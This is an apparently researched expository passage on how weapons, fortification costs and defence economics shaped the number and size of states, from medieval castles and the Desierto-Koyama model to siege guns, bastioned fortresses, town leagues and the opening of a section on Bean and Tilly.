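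Third parties can also prevent one state from absorbing the rest when m is high. Suppose three states have 40, 35 and 25 units, and the larger force always wins. If the first conquered the third, it would have 65 units and could then conquer the second, so the second has a strong reason to defend the third. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, studied this kind of reasoning in a model where nothing outside the states enforces their agreements. They concluded that anarchy is stable in at least one possible world, "albeit an abstract one". The claim is modest, but it shows that high decisiveness does not guarantee hegemony.

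Levine and Modica, in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, emphasize the influence of outsiders instead of m. In their model, societies compete over long periods and more powerful states have the advantage. When outsiders have little influence, the system tends towards hegemony, or rule by one dominant state. These hegemons don't govern especially well. In a simple version of the model, they tax too much and pay their officials too well, and the groups most likely to overthrow them are fanatical bands that pursue power without regard to their own members' incentives. On this account, two regions with identical weapons could have very different numbers of states if a power that nobody in one region can subdue keeps intervening there.

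### Distance and differing preferences

The formulas so far put all the rivals at the same place, but armies weaken as they march. The economist Kenneth Boulding called the rate at which this happens the loss of strength gradient. In its simplest form, a polity with strength H at home has strength

H − s·d

at distance d, where s is the strength it loses per unit of distance. Suppose one kingdom has a home strength of 100 and its neighbour 60, their capitals are 30 days' march apart, and an army loses 2 units a day. The larger kingdom's army arrives at the smaller capital with a strength of 40 and loses to the 60 waiting for it. The border settles 25 days from the larger capital, where both can bring a strength of 50. If a new road cuts the loss to 1 unit a day, the army arrives with 70 and the smaller kingdom disappears. In general, the smaller one survives if the difference in home strength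 is less than s times the distance between the capitals.

Distance also weakens the case for merging. If one partner's troops must travel to the fighting, the merged polity has less than two units against the outsider's one. With fixed effort and m = 2, merging still pays unless those troops lose more than 59 per cent of their strength on the way. At m = 1.2 the limit is only 22 per cent. Distant partners therefore gain from merging only if military technology is very decisive or their troops lose little strength in travelling.

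*The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* adds economies of scale in violence to Boulding's gradient and tests the resulting model in an experiment that varied the fixed cost of entering a conflict. Higher fixed costs made exclusive territories more likely, as the model predicted, and median behaviour was close to the prediction in every version of the experiment. Laboratory players may not behave as rulers do, but the finding fits the siege-train example, in which the high cost of entry kept the small town out of the contest.

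The cost of governing people who want different things needs a formula of its own, and the best-known one comes from the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore. They imagine people spread evenly along a line, with those who live far apart wanting different policies. Each country has a fixed cost K, for defence, courts and so on, which its s inhabitants share. Its government sits in the middle, and each person loses an amount a for every unit of distance from it. The average distance is s/4, so the average cost per person is

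K/s + a·s/4

The first part falls as the country grows and the second part rises. Their sum is smallest when s = 2√(K/a). If K is 100 million coins and a is one coin per million people of distance, this size is 20 million people. Each person then pays 5 coins in tax and loses on average the equivalent of 5 coins by living under policies they would not have chosen. If a new kind of fortress or fleet raises K fourfold, this size doubles to 40 million and the number of countries halves.

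Real countries need not end up at the cheapest size. People at the edge of the country of 20 million pay the same tax as everyone else but lose 10 coins' worth through unwanted policies, so they would be best off in a country of about 14 million. Alesina and Spolaore conclude that when citizens decide borders by vote, countries will be smaller and more numerous than would be cheapest overall. Rulers push for larger states. Rosa compares a state whose taxpayers cannot control its rulers to a company whose managers ignore the shareholders, and argues that such a state seeks territory to increase its turnover, while a democratic one prefers to limit its spending.

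Weapons affect this trade-off through K and m. In the three-rival example with fixed effort, a merger at m = 2 raises the partners' joint chance of winning by 13 percentage points, so merging is worthwhile only if the burden of sharing a law, church and tax system is less than 13 per cent of the prize. At m = 1, merging does not raise their chance, so two peoples who dislike each other's laws have no military reason to share them unless one cannot afford its own walls.

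## Castles and divided rule in medieval Europe

From the tenth century onwards, many people in western Europe could afford to build castles, and the countryside filled with them. A castle was a fortified home with high walls, ditches and a strong central tower called a keep. Kings owned some, but most belonged to barons, the great landowners who held their land under a king. Historians have long treated these private castles as a main reason why kings had only loose control over their kingdoms, and so as an example of cheap defence keeping power divided.

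### How a castle kept a king out

A wall, like narrow ground, leaves most of an attacking army with nobody to fight. The attackers can climb, dig or batter their way in at a few points, or wait for the defenders' food to run out. A few dozen men could therefore hold out against a much larger force. In 1403 and 1404, about thirty men held Caernarfon Castle in Wales against the rebel leader Owain Glyndŵr and his French allies.

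Attackers struggled to sustain long sieges. Soldiers who served in return for land commonly owed about forty days a year, after which a king had to pay them or let them go home, and a besieging army soon ate all the food nearby. A castle therefore needed only enough strength and supplies "to withstand a few months' siege", according to the historian W. L. Warren, quoted in *Castles* (Desierto and Koyama 2026).

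A king also could not safely march past a castle, because the garrison could ride out and attack his supplies. Another historian, R. Allen Brown, thought that castles mattered more as bases for controlling the surrounding land than as defences. A king who wanted to subdue his barons had to take their castles one by one. England had 225 baronial castles in 1154, so taking them all at three sieges a year would have lasted 75 years.

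A king could still take any single castle if he was determined enough. Richard I of England spent about £12,000 on Château Gaillard in Normandy, and Philip Augustus of France captured it in 1204 after a siege of about six months. King John took Rochester Castle in about seven weeks in 1215, after his men dug under a corner of the keep. A baron who defied the king alone was therefore in danger, but he was safer if the king had to besiege many other castles as well.

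Fairly minor lords could build small castles. Archaeologists in Denmark have found so many small fortifications from the early twelfth century that, according to *Large Castles and Large War Machines in Denmark and The Baltic*, it is absurd to imagine they were all royal. The minimum viable size of a state could be as small as one landowner's estate, at least if nobody attacked it very hard.

Winning battles did little to change this. Of the 60 engagements that Desierto and Koyama listed from the English barons' civil war against the crown in 1215–1217, 54 were sieges or other fights over castles, and only three were pitched battles. Decisiveness was probably low in such a war, because a king with the larger army had few chances to use all of it at once.

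### Counting the crown's castles

The standard definition of a modern state is an organisation with a monopoly on the use of force in its territory. In *Tracing the Origins of the Early Modern State* (2022), the political scientists Cappelen and Hariri measure how close a ruler had come to that monopoly by the share of castles that the crown controlled.

Cappelen and Hariri's data record each castle's location and owner year by year, and a second dataset totals ownership within each polity. The castles come from national registries, according to the University of Copenhagen's project page, *Castles*. Cappelen and Hariri report that the crown's share of castles agrees well with historians' accounts of state formation in Denmark, Sweden and England. Their published article, *The State and the Monopolization of Violence* (2026), covers the years 1000 to 1700. According to Desierto and Koyama,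 the data show a gradual monopolisation of force from the late Middle Ages onwards. Cappelen and Hariri regard private castles as a threat to rulers, who banned new ones and conquered or demolished old ones.

Desierto and Koyama used the same data for England, France and Castile between 1088 and 1500, and found no overall trend towards royal ownership. The crown owned about 24 per cent of the castles in England and 8 per cent in France, and its share in Castile never rose above 39 per cent. The two findings are compatible if the monopoly came mostly after 1500. But Henry II of England and Philip Augustus of France, two of the strongest medieval kings, ruled in this period, so either they did little to build a state or royal castle ownership is a poor measure of what they did.

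A count of castles by owner probably gives an incomplete picture of who held power, because owning a castle was different from controlling it. Under a rule that historians call *renderability*, best attested in France, a baron had to hand over his castle when his lord had reasonable cause to demand it, such as an invasion. The officers who ran royal castles often acted with some independence from the king. Late in the period, the count can also overstate a crown's power, because a crown could own many worthless castles. In 1609 the English Exchequer listed 60 royal castles and described nearly all of them as very ruinous or decayed, although the crown was much stronger than it had been in 1154.

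Agreement with historians is also a weaker check than it seems. Desierto and Koyama point out that most medieval chroniclers were clergymen who favoured kings over nobles, as did later lawyers in royal service. If modern historians inherited that view, they may count private castles as disorder for the same reason that the measure does. Historians have partly moved away from it. According to *Seigneurial violence in Medieval Europe*, scholars for most of the twentieth century thought that violence by lords rose as royal power fell, but they now tend to see it as a necessary part of medieval society that was limited by rules.

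The castle data also suggest that weapons were not the only influence on royal power. Cappelen (2024), in *No Centralization Without Population*, found that the crown later held a smaller share of castles in places that lost more people to the fourteenth-century Black Death, and that the gap lasted for centuries. Neighbouring regions had much the same siege equipment, so something else probably caused the difference, such as how many people were left to tax.

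### A model in which castles help the king

Desierto and Koyama think that, contrary to the usual account, private castles made kingdoms larger and more stable, because a baron who could defend himself against the king could risk joining him.

Their model has one king and N barons. Each baron has resources worth e, of which c is the value of his castles and whatever lies inside and near them. The king approaches the barons one at a time and asks each to pledge all his resources every year in return for σ, the smallest share of the realm's total resources that the baron will accept.

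If the king pays the newcomer out of his own share, everyone stays loyal. If he cuts the shares of barons who joined earlier, some of them rebel. A rebel loses his share for that period and takes back only what he can defend, which is his castle and the goods it protects.

The newcomer sees what the king has done and either accepts the king's terms or fights. If he fights, his chance of winning rises with the difference between his resources and the realm's. If he wins, he stays independent for the rest of the game, and if he loses, he joins on the terms he refused. A rebellion weakens the king and so improves the newcomer's chances.

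The king's temptation is easy to work out if the newcomer joins peacefully either way. Let E be the realm's resources with the newcomer included, and s the share the king has left after paying him honestly. The king then gets sE. If he instead takes back the share σ of one older baron, he gets a larger share of a smaller realm:

(s + σ)(E − c)

The king gains by cheating only if c is less than σE/(s + σ). Suppose the realm has 200 units (E), the king's honest share is 60 per cent (s) and the older baron's is 20 per cent (σ). Honesty gives the king 120. If the baron can take 20 units away with him (c), cheating gives the king 80 per cent of 180, or 144. If the baron can take 80, cheating gives the king 96. The break-even point is 50, so the king keeps his promise to any baron who can defend more than that. If the newcomer might fight, the king gains less by cheating, because he would face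 the newcomer without the rebels' castles.

From payoffs like these, Desierto and Koyama derive threshold values for the barons' castles. Above one set of thresholds, the king never cheats and nobody rebels, so they call the realm *consolidated*. Above another set, every baron joins without a fight, so the realm is *large*. A realm whose barons have many valuable castles is therefore large and has few rebellions, while one with few castles is small and has more rebellions. With a moderate number of castles, the realm is either large but rebellious or peaceful but small.

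This argument is sounder for the king than for the barons. The published proof that castles make barons willing to join relies on the claim that castles lower a newcomer's odds of beating the king during a rebellion. Under the model's own rule, castles raise those odds, because rebels who withdraw their castles leave the king with less to fight with. But the odds don't affect the newcomer's choice. If he fights and loses, he gets what he would have got by accepting, so he will fight whenever independence is worth more to him than membership. Castles can still make membership more attractive by discouraging the king from cheating his barons, but the model doesn't guarantee that this is enough to make every baron join.

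In the example, a baron must be able to take away 50 units to restrain the king, but he receives only 40 for staying. In the model, he can leave only if the king cheats him. A real baron would probably leave anyway, unless the realm gave him something not counted in those 40 units, such as help against raiders or a hostile neighbour.

The model also leaves out the defensive advantage of castles, on which the usual account depends. When a newcomer fights the king, his castle adds only its value to his strength, as cattle or coin would. But thirty men behind a wall can resist an army that would destroy them in a field. If the model allowed for that, more of the barons who chose to fight would stay independent, and castles could make the realm smaller.

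### Evidence from England and France

Desierto and Koyama support the model with historical examples of kingdoms that grew. After 1066, baronial castles helped the dukes of Normandy extend their rule over England, which was much larger than Normandy. In the twelfth century, semi-independent lords in Gascony, in south-western France, accepted Henry II as their lord.

The English case does not fit the model closely. In the model, the barons own their castles before the king approaches them. Most of the barons who built castles in Norman England were the conqueror's followers, and they built on land he had just given them. He was using private castles to hold territory he had won, rather than persuading independent lords to join him. Gascony is closer to the model, but Henry gained his claim to it by marrying Eleanor of Aquitaine, and historians have long argued that he governed his French lands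 loosely.

Philip Augustus's treatment of castles is better evidence that strong kings did not generally want to own every castle. He built and seized many, but he also gave many away. In the remote Auvergne, he gave three to one lord and nine to two bishops between them. When he conquered Normandy, he also granted castles there to his followers. He required recipients to return their castles on request, so he kept a claim on them without having to pay for all the garrisons.

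Some evidence also suggests that castles gave barons a check on the king. Desierto, Hall and Koyama recorded the castles and family ties of all the English barons for a study of the 1215 revolt that produced Magna Carta, the charter limiting the king's powers. A baron was more likely to rebel if the rebels in his family network owned more castles. This shows who joined a rebellion once it had begun, but not whether castles made rebellions rarer, which the model requires. King John provoked a rebellion even though his barons had plenty of castles.

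Cannon made castles less valuable in the fifteenth century, which allows a more direct test of the model. England then had frequent rebellions and civil wars between 1450 and 1500, as the model predicts. Desierto and Koyama grant that these wars had many causes. They also contrast England, where nobles had their own guns, with France, where the crown gathered most of the artillery and there was less instability. So the distribution of the new weapons may have mattered as much as the weakening of castles. By their count, pitched battles rose to 20 of the 54 engagements in the Wars of the Roses, the main English civil wars of the period, but the other 34 were still sieges or fights over castles. That is a smaller change than their description of sieges as relatively unimportant would suggest.

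### Raids, collapse and the order of events

Private castles spread too late to have caused the original break-up of royal power in western Europe. In the eighth century, the Carolingian kings of the Franks restored some central authority over a large part of the continent. They ruled through counts, who were royal officials rather than hereditary lords, and raised much of their army from free men who served part-time. They had no strong tax system and relied on conquest and booty. When expansion stopped, the empire broke up, and power passed to provincial nobles.

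Raids made this worse. Vikings attacked more often after about 800, and their longships let them travel far up rivers and choose where to land. The Magyars, horsemen based on the Hungarian plain, raided hundreds of miles from home. No royal army could guard every place at once, especially as the threats came from several directions, so defence fell to whoever was nearby. China's threats, by comparison, came mainly from one direction.

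Raids did not always lead to private castles, however. In England, Alfred the Great answered the Vikings with *burhs*, fortified places of refuge that the king built and controlled. Frankish kings also tried to keep control. In the Edict of Pîtres (864), Charles the Bald ordered the demolition of strongholds that people had built without his permission. *The Edict of Pîtres, Carolingian Defence against the Vikings* (2020) re-examines the edict and other sources and finds "serious problems" with the usual story, which traces the castle back to Charles's defences against the Vikings. The dates also raise doubts, because private castles multiplied most in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, after the Magyar raids had ended and long after the Viking attacks on France.

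Most likely, royal authority collapsed because kings lacked revenue and faced raids and internal wars, local lords took over defence, and castles then made the lords' power very hard to undo. *Private force and the making of states* describes kings of the late eleventh century as private contestants who competed for public authority on equal footing with their rivals. If this sequence is right, castles better explain why power stayed divided than why it became divided.

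### Staying out and joining safely

Cappelen and Hariri ask how much of the force in a territory belongs to one ruler, while Desierto and Koyama ask how many lords accept one king. France could score low on the first measure and high on the second, because its barons held more than nine in ten of the castles but still recognised a single crown. Whether France was one polity or hundreds depends on whether a lord who could shut his gates against the king counts as independent. If independence means controlling the local force, many lords were independent, at least during a rebellion.

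A realm in which barons kept their castles saved less money than a full merger would have, because the barons still paid for the castles and the king still paid for a force that could besiege them.

Cheap defence can therefore keep powers separate, as in the usual account, or make it safe for them to join a larger union. They are more likely to join when the union offers something a small power can't get alone, and when the small power can keep its defences after joining. Castles were unusually easy to keep, because a baron who pledged his castle to the king went on living in it. If he had pledged only money or foot soldiers, he would have had much less to take back when the king broke his word.

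## Siege guns, new fortresses and the choice between alliance and merger

Castles and town walls protected barons and towns because attackers could seldom knock them down. According to *Collections* (2021), a series on the military history blog ACOUP, medieval builders worried less about breaches than about enemies climbing over the wall, traitors opening the gate, and hunger. They therefore made walls tall and thin, since stone used for thickness couldn't add height. Siege guns made this a bad design, and Europeans took most of a century to find a better one. The new design was very expensive, and Mangini and Petroff (2022), in *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation*, think the expense pushed independent towns into larger states.

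### From bombards to bastions

Guns appear in European records from 1326, but for about a century they did little harm to walls. They were short, inaccurate and slow to fire, and they sometimes exploded. *Learning When to Fight* (Tchaouchev, 2025), a study of fifteenth-century sieges, repeats the story of a German gunner who fired three shots in one day and had to make a pilgrimage to Rome to show that he had not used witchcraft. Armies bought guns anyway because they cost less than trebuchets and other siege engines, and mostly used them to fire over walls rather than at them.

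Two improvements made guns effective against walls. In the 1410s and 1420s, powder-makers began mixing the ingredients with water to form coarse grains, which gave off more energy when they burned. By the 1430s, gunsmiths were making longer barrels, in which the burning powder pushed the ball for longer. Both changes made the ball faster, so it hit harder and flew straight enough for several guns to aim at the same stretch of wall. By the early 1440s, good guns could reliably break the walls that had frustrated besiegers for two centuries.

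Charles VII of France used bombards, the large guns of the period, to retake towns from the English in the 1430s and 1440s. His artillery officers, the brothers Jean and Gaspard Bureau, standardised the guns' calibres and recruited more gunners. Normandy fell in 1449–1450 and Gascony by 1453. It is hard to say how much the guns contributed. Burgundy, England's strongest ally on the continent, had changed sides in 1435, and Charles's tax reforms paid for a much larger army. The English had taken several of the same places thirty years earlier by traditional methods.

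Guns lowered the cost of attack mainly by saving time. A king paid a large sum in advance for metal, powder and gunners, and could then hope to finish a siege in weeks instead of months. The offence-defence balance therefore shifted only towards attackers who could afford a siege train.

The most famous demonstration was the siege of Constantinople, which the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II captured in May 1453 after 53 days. No besieger had breached the city's land walls in the thousand years since their construction. Mehmed had up to 70 guns, which fired more than 5,000 shots, or nearly a hundred a day. Tchaouchev argues that the guns were no better than western ones, and European gunsmiths had cast some of them. The Ottomans used them better, aiming batteries of three or more guns at a single point and bringing enough ammunition to keep firing, so the defenders had no time to repair the damage.

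These guns were very hard to move. One that the Ottomans cast in 1464 weighed almost 17 tonnes. Around 1470, French and Burgundian founders developed smaller guns that could travel with an army, and Charles VIII of France brought a train of them on wheeled carriages when he invaded Italy in 1494. Mobility increased the returns to scale, because a siege train that can reach the next town in a few days can take several in one summer, which spreads its cost over more conquests. A small state that might fight over one or two towns in a generation gains much less from owning a siege train.

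Italian engineers first responded by piling earth against their old walls to absorb the shot. By about 1525 they had settled on a new plan, the *bastioned fortress* or trace italienne. Its thick walls were low, which gave gunners less to hit, and arrow-shaped platforms called bastions stuck out at the corners. Guns on each bastion could fire along the face of the neighbouring walls, so attackers had no blind spot to shelter in. They had to go back to surrounding the town and starving it, which was slow and extremely expensive.

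The new fortress made defence expensive too. A town needed guns to put on the bastions and soldiers to man them, and it had to keep rebuilding as guns improved. Some fortresses were out of date before their builders finished them. So the offence-defence balance could swing back towards defenders while the minimum viable size went up, as in the earlier example of the fort and the two towns.

European History Online (EGO, 2019) describes the changes in European gunpowder warfare as "more evolutionary than revolutionary". The dates support this, since two hundred years separate the first recorded guns from the settled bastion plan. A slow change should eliminate fewer small polities than a sudden one, because it gives them time to save money, find allies or copy their neighbours.

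### How the news from Constantinople changed sieges

Commanders nearly always negotiated before a siege. If both sides agreed about who would win, the weaker one had good reason to accept terms. Before Constantinople fell in 1453, they could easily disagree, because opinions about guns varied so much. The writer Christine de Pizan thought it took 248 guns to capture a well-defended place, about as many as the whole kingdom of France had in the 1450s. Tchaouchev suggests that the city's fall settled the question. Once defenders knew what guns could do to the best walls in Europe, more of them would surrender without a siege, starting in places that heard the news early.

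He collected 357 sieges in western and central Europe between 1443 and 1463, each with at least two independent records, and assigned them to Catholic dioceses. To estimate how early each diocese learned the details, he used medieval shipping costs to find the cheapest route there from Constantinople. He then compared near and distant dioceses before and after 1453.

In the five years after the fall of Constantinople, a diocese one standard deviation closer to the city (a typical gap from the average) had about 94 per cent fewer sieges than it otherwise would have, or 0.9 fewer. Over ten years the reduction was 80 per cent. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the 1450s, which is consistent with the news having reached everyone by then.

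The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The five-year estimate uses only the 73 dioceses that had at least one siege in the period, and its standard error is compatible with anything from a third fewer sieges to almost no sieges. A simpler calculation that doesn't compare dioceses within the same polity gives a reduction of about 53 per cent.

Tchaouchev also looked for other explanations. Rulers near the Ottomans might have stopped fighting each other out of fear, but he found no decline in the number of wars near Constantinople. The French campaigns in Normandy and Gascony produced no similar pattern around Rouen or Bordeaux. Italy is still a problem, because it is close to Constantinople by sea and the Peace of Lodi ended a war between Milan and Venice in 1454. He repeated the analysis leaving out one polity at a time, but this cannot remove the effect of a peace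 among several polities.

Fewer sieges did not mean fewer wars. Tchaouchev suggests that some defenders surrendered and others marched out to meet the attackers in the open, where guns were less useful. At Bamburgh Castle in northern England in 1464, the besiegers displayed their guns and threatened to behead one member of the garrison for every shot they had to fire at the wall, starting with the commander. The garrison surrendered soon after the firing began.

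A town that surrenders because it has heard about the fall of Constantinople loses its independence just as a town taken by assault does. Tchaouchev's data cover sieges and wars but not surrenders, so they can't show how many places changed hands this way. They do suggest that a count of sieges would underestimate the effect of guns on small polities.

### One wall around many towns

A hundred square towns, each one unit wide, need 4 units of wall apiece, or 400 in all. If they form a ten-by-ten block, a single wall around the block is 40 units long. A shared wall around N towns in a square block is 4√N units long, or 4/√N per town.

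By the same formula, the smallest group of towns that can afford its own walls grows with the square of the price of walls. Suppose that each town can spend 4 coins on walls. At 1 coin per unit of wall, a town can just afford its own. If the new fortifications cost 4 coins per unit, a single town needs 16 coins and has only 4, but sixteen towns together need 64 coins and have 64. At 10 coins per unit, it takes a hundred towns.

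Real borders are messier, and their shape affects how much wall is needed. A hundred towns in a single row need 202 units of wall, compared with 40 in a square block, and a hundred towns scattered among hostile neighbours still need the full 400. Many principalities in the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union that covered most of central Europe, were scattered in this way.

A wall around many towns must also enclose the fields between them. Suppose a hundred towns, each one unit square, form a square grid, and each sits in the middle of farmland ten units across. The block is 100 units wide, so a wall around it is 400 units long. A hundred separate town walls would have the same total length but would not protect the crops. This may partly explain why European rulers mostly fortified particular towns near the border and left gaps between them. Mangini and Petroff point out that Rome and Ming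 China preferred continuous walls.

Gaps between fortresses were tolerable because an invader could seldom just march through them. Armies came to capture rich towns and lived partly on plunder, so they had to find a town they could take. An invader who marched past a fortress also left an enemy garrison behind him, as he did when he passed a castle.

Fortifying only the 36 towns on the edge of the block takes 144 units of wall, still much less than 400. But at 4 coins per unit, the wall costs 576 coins, and a hundred towns have only 400. The smallest square block that can pay for its own defence now has 225 towns instead of 16. The messier version therefore saves less wall than the simple one but requires a larger polity.

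Pooling also adds a risk. If only the border is fortified, an enemy who takes one fortress can reach everything behind it, whereas he would gain only one town if each town had its own wall. Mangini and Petroff think this helps to explain why some large states collapsed.

### Evidence from more than 6,000 towns

Several historians and economists, including Richard Bean in 1973, had already argued that the new weapons favoured larger states. Mangini and Petroff gave fortifications the main role and tested whether the new fortresses were built in the locations expected under pooled defence.

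Mangini and Petroff combined a map by the historian Heinz Stoob, which shows the defences of 6,378 towns between central France and the Polish-Russian border, with maps of state borders at five-year intervals. Stoob's map distinguishes six kinds of wall, from earthworks to bastions, and dates each wall to one of four periods: before 1190, 1190–1250, 1250–1450 and 1450–1800. Mangini and Petroff took 1450 as the date when siege guns became effective. They called a wall *complex* if it could certainly withstand cannon, which meant bastions and the somewhat simpler earth-backed works called bulwarks. The map leaves out Britain, western France and nearly all of Italy, where engineers developed the bastioned fortress.

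For each town, they divided its distance from the nearest border by its distance from the centre of its state. A low ratio means the town is near the border. The typical ratio was about 65 per cent lower for walls built after 1450 than for earlier ones.

Part of this difference probably comes from the method. Stoob's dates are too vague to show where the border was when a wall was built, so Mangini and Petroff used each town's lowest ratio in the period. The last period covers more than three centuries of moving borders, which gave every town more chances to be near one. Comparing only walls built after 1450 avoids this problem. In that comparison, bastions had a ratio about a third lower than bulwarks, and complex walls were also closer to borders than simple ones, but both results are much less certain than the main one.

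The pattern was the same in France. Before guns, strong town walls there were as likely to be in the interior as near the border. Afterwards, new fortresses clustered along the eastern border as it moved outwards, many of them part of the plan that the engineer Vauban carried out for Louis XIV. Some were built by more than one state. Spain and France each improved the walls of Gravelines, on the Channel coast, as it changed hands, and France captured Dole while the Spanish were still building its fortifications.

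Mangini and Petroff then asked whether fortresses were built where small polities were disappearing. They divided the map into squares of half a degree, about 55 kilometres from north to south, and measured how much border vanished in each. The average square lost 49 kilometres of border between 1190 and 1450, and 87 kilometres between 1450 and 1790. The second period is longer, so the rate per century rose only from about 19 to 26 kilometres.

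Squares that received a complex wall lost more border than the rest, but only after 1600, some 75 years after engineers settled on the bastioned plan and 150 years after the fall of Constantinople. Mangini and Petroff explain the delay by arguing that towns give up their independence only under threat, and that the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) was the first war to threaten nearly every town on the map. The war itself could also have consolidated territory, with the winners then fortifying what they had taken. Stoob's map puts everything after 1450 into one period, so the data can't show whether the fortress or the merger came first.

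Limestone offers another way to find out who was paying. Builders needed it for good stone and for mortar, and it was expensive to haul, so a town that paid for its own walls had a harder time if it was far from a deposit. A king with the taxes of many towns could build wherever he needed a fortress. Before 1450, towns near limestone were indeed more likely to build in stone, and after 1450 the relationship disappears. (The text of the draft describes this change with the wrong sign, but the table has the sign that the argument needs.)

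Even before 1450, a town ten times as far from limestone as another was only about one to one and a half percentage points less likely to build a stone wall. After 1450, new walls were far rarer and the new fortresses relied more on earth. Both changes would weaken the relationship whoever was paying. The limestone result is consistent with states taking over the cost of walls, but it would be fairly weak evidence alone.

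Towns that went straight from no stone wall to a bulwark or bastion are a better sign of outside money, because a town that had never managed a stone wall probably didn't pay for a bastion alone. These towns were about 22 per cent closer to a border that later vanished than towns that never built in stone. Squares with a gun foundry were more likely to have a complex wall, by 22 to 36 percentage points. This could mean that nearby guns frightened towns into building, or that towns with bastions bought guns to put on them.

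The paper still seems to be unpublished. In June 2026, Petroff described it as a draft, with nearly the same abstract, in *Historical Political Economy*, a page listing current research. The paper's results are fairly good evidence that states put their best fortresses near their borders. They are weaker evidence that the cost of fortresses made towns join states, because the same results would appear if states grew for other reasons and then fortified what they had.

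### Why towns did not simply ally

An alliance could save as much on walls as a single state. Independent towns could pay into a common fund and build the same fortresses while keeping their own laws. Similarly, in Lanchester's model, two armies fight equally well whether they serve one government or two. Town leagues were common in medieval Europe, so people of the time could have thought of such an arrangement.

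Money was the most obvious difficulty. In the block of 225 towns, 56 are on the edge and 169 are inside, and almost every coin has to go to fortresses on the edge. If one interior town keeps its 4 coins, the fortresses lose less than half a per cent of their funding, and the town is practically as safe as before. Every other interior town can reason the same way, and if they all keep their coins, each edge town has only its own 4 coins for a fortress that costs 16.

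The Hanseatic League, an association of trading towns around the Baltic and the North Sea, had this problem. *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (Abramson 2016) describes how the League depended on voluntary payments and could only expel a town that refused. When it went to war with Denmark in the 1360s, it could not make all its members take part. It won anyway and gained territory in what is now southern Sweden. Mangini and Petroff say it gave up this territory because no member would pay to hold it. The example is not clear-cut, since the peace treaty of 1370 had granted the League the fortresses there for only fifteen years.

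Expulsion was a real threat to a merchant town, since it meant losing trading privileges abroad. The threat is less effective at making towns pay for fortresses, because a ring of fortresses protects the towns inside it whether they pay or not.

Even where expulsion hurts, the threat of it is weaker when the league is less likely to last. Suppose membership is worth 5 coins a year to a town and costs 4. A town that stops paying saves 4 coins this year and loses a net gain of 1 coin in every later year, so it will pay only if it expects the league to survive for at least four more years. Mangini and Petroff argue that guns shortened towns' time horizons, because a town that might fall next summer has less reason to protect its reputation. But danger also makes each year of protection worth more, which gives towns more reason to pay. If membership were worth 8 coins instead of 5, a town would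 need to expect only one more year of the league to keep paying.

Towns on the border have a different reason to spend too little. Suppose an extra bastion would cost a border town 5 coins, save it 3 coins in damage, and save nine towns behind it 1 coin each. The bastion is worth 12 coins to the group, but the border town will not build it unless the others pay at least 2 coins towards it. A single government could order the town to build, whereas an alliance has to negotiate, and each of the nine would prefer the other eight to pay.

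A rich interior town may also prefer a fortress of its own. In the example, this costs 16 coins, enough to pay for one of the border fortresses. Mangini and Petroff call such walls wasteful, and for the group they are. But the town also gains protection against its allies, who might have been its enemies a few years before. In 1159 the Italian town of Cremona allegedly paid the emperor Frederick Barbarossa to attack its neighbour Crema, which he destroyed.

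Allies had the same fear in the Dutch Republic, the union of provinces that broke away from Spain in the late sixteenth century. Delft stopped its rival, The Hague, from building walls in case it became too powerful. When Spanish troops later threatened the region, Delft suggested burning The Hague down so that the enemy couldn't use it.

Siena and Antwerp show how expensive it was for a city to build fortifications alone. In 1553, Siena began building bastioned fortifications to defend against an attack from Florence. It finished before the Florentine army arrived, but by then it couldn't afford enough mercenaries. The city held out for more than a year, so Mangini and Petroff exaggerate when they write that it surrendered quickly, but it gave up in April 1555 and lost its independence. To survive, a state had to be large enough to pay for a garrison as well as walls.

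Antwerp began building new walls in 1542, which strained its finances so badly that it had trouble defending itself in the religious conflicts of the 1560s. Unlike Siena, it was already part of a much larger state, the Habsburg Netherlands, yet it still paid much of the cost. Joining a state therefore did not guarantee a city help in paying for its walls.

The Swabian League of Cities, an alliance of southern German towns, had trouble with command as well as money. It started with 14 towns in 1376 and grew to about 40. In 1385, according to Abramson, it could raise more than 12,000 infantry and 1,200 cavalry, an army comparable to a major power's. Three years later it lost the Battle of Döffingen to a smaller force of nobles, partly because some forty commissioners, one for each town, had to approve its army's manoeuvres. The League dissolved in 1389.

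Döffingen does not fit the argument about guns well, because it was fought decades before guns could break good walls. The nobles who won were allies too, so the battle also does not show that alliances lose to states. They seem to have agreed more easily than the losers did on who gave the orders, but a league could have fixed that problem by appointing one general, without giving up anything else.

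Other alliances did much better. In 1499 about 6,000 soldiers of the Swiss Confederacy beat an imperial army of 15,000 or more at Dornach. Mangini and Petroff count the Confederacy among the failures because its Protestant and Catholic members went to war with each other in 1529 and 1531, but it survived both conflicts. The Dutch Republic fought Spain until 1648 and won its independence, despite quarrels between its towns. Each province owed a fixed share of the war budget, and Holland owed more than half. A member that large has much less reason to free-ride, because it would lose a great deal if the defence failed.

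Mangini and Petroff support their claim about alliances with cases like these, not statistics, and they chose mostly leagues that ran into trouble. A fair comparison would also count the kingdoms that broke up. Still, the difficulties they describe are real, and a ruler who could tax the interior and give orders to the border could avoid them.

Merger also depends on promises that may be broken. Interior towns that send their taxes to the border and let their old walls decay must trust the ruler to defend them and to respect the terms on which they joined. If he breaks these promises, a town without walls, unlike a baron with a castle, has little means of defending itself. In 1626 the French crown ordered the demolition of fortresses not needed on the frontier, which saved money and made rebellion harder.

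Towns that share fortifications each need less wall, which gives them a reason to cooperate but only sometimes a reason to merge. If they can enforce promises to contribute, for example through a court they all obey or a deposit that a defaulter forfeits, they can have the fortresses and remain separate. Shared defence favours merger only where nobody can enforce those promises, so it matters a great deal whether AI agents could make binding agreements.

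## Rising war costs and the survival of larger states in Bean and Tilly

Fortresses were only one of the costs of war, and a polity that could not raise enough money was in danger wherever its borders ran. It could raise more by having more taxpayers or by taking more from each of them. Suppose that a defence good enough to survive costs F coins a year and that the ruler can collect t coins per head. The smallest polity that can pay for it has

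N = F/t

people. If F is 100,000 and t is half a coin, the minimum viable size is 200,000 people. If new weapons raise F fourfold, the minimum rises to 800,000, but a ruler who also learns to collect twice as much from each person can manage with 400,000.

The economic historian Richard Bean attributed the rise of larger states mainly to an increase in F. The sociologist Charles Tilly and several later economists put more weight on t.

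### Bean on infantry, cannon and taxes

In the early 1970s, the economists Douglass North and Robert Thomas argued that Europe's sustained growth depended on institutions that came with the nation-state. Bean (1973), in *War and the Birth of the Nation State*, argued that nation-states arose because changes in warfare had made small polities too weak to last.

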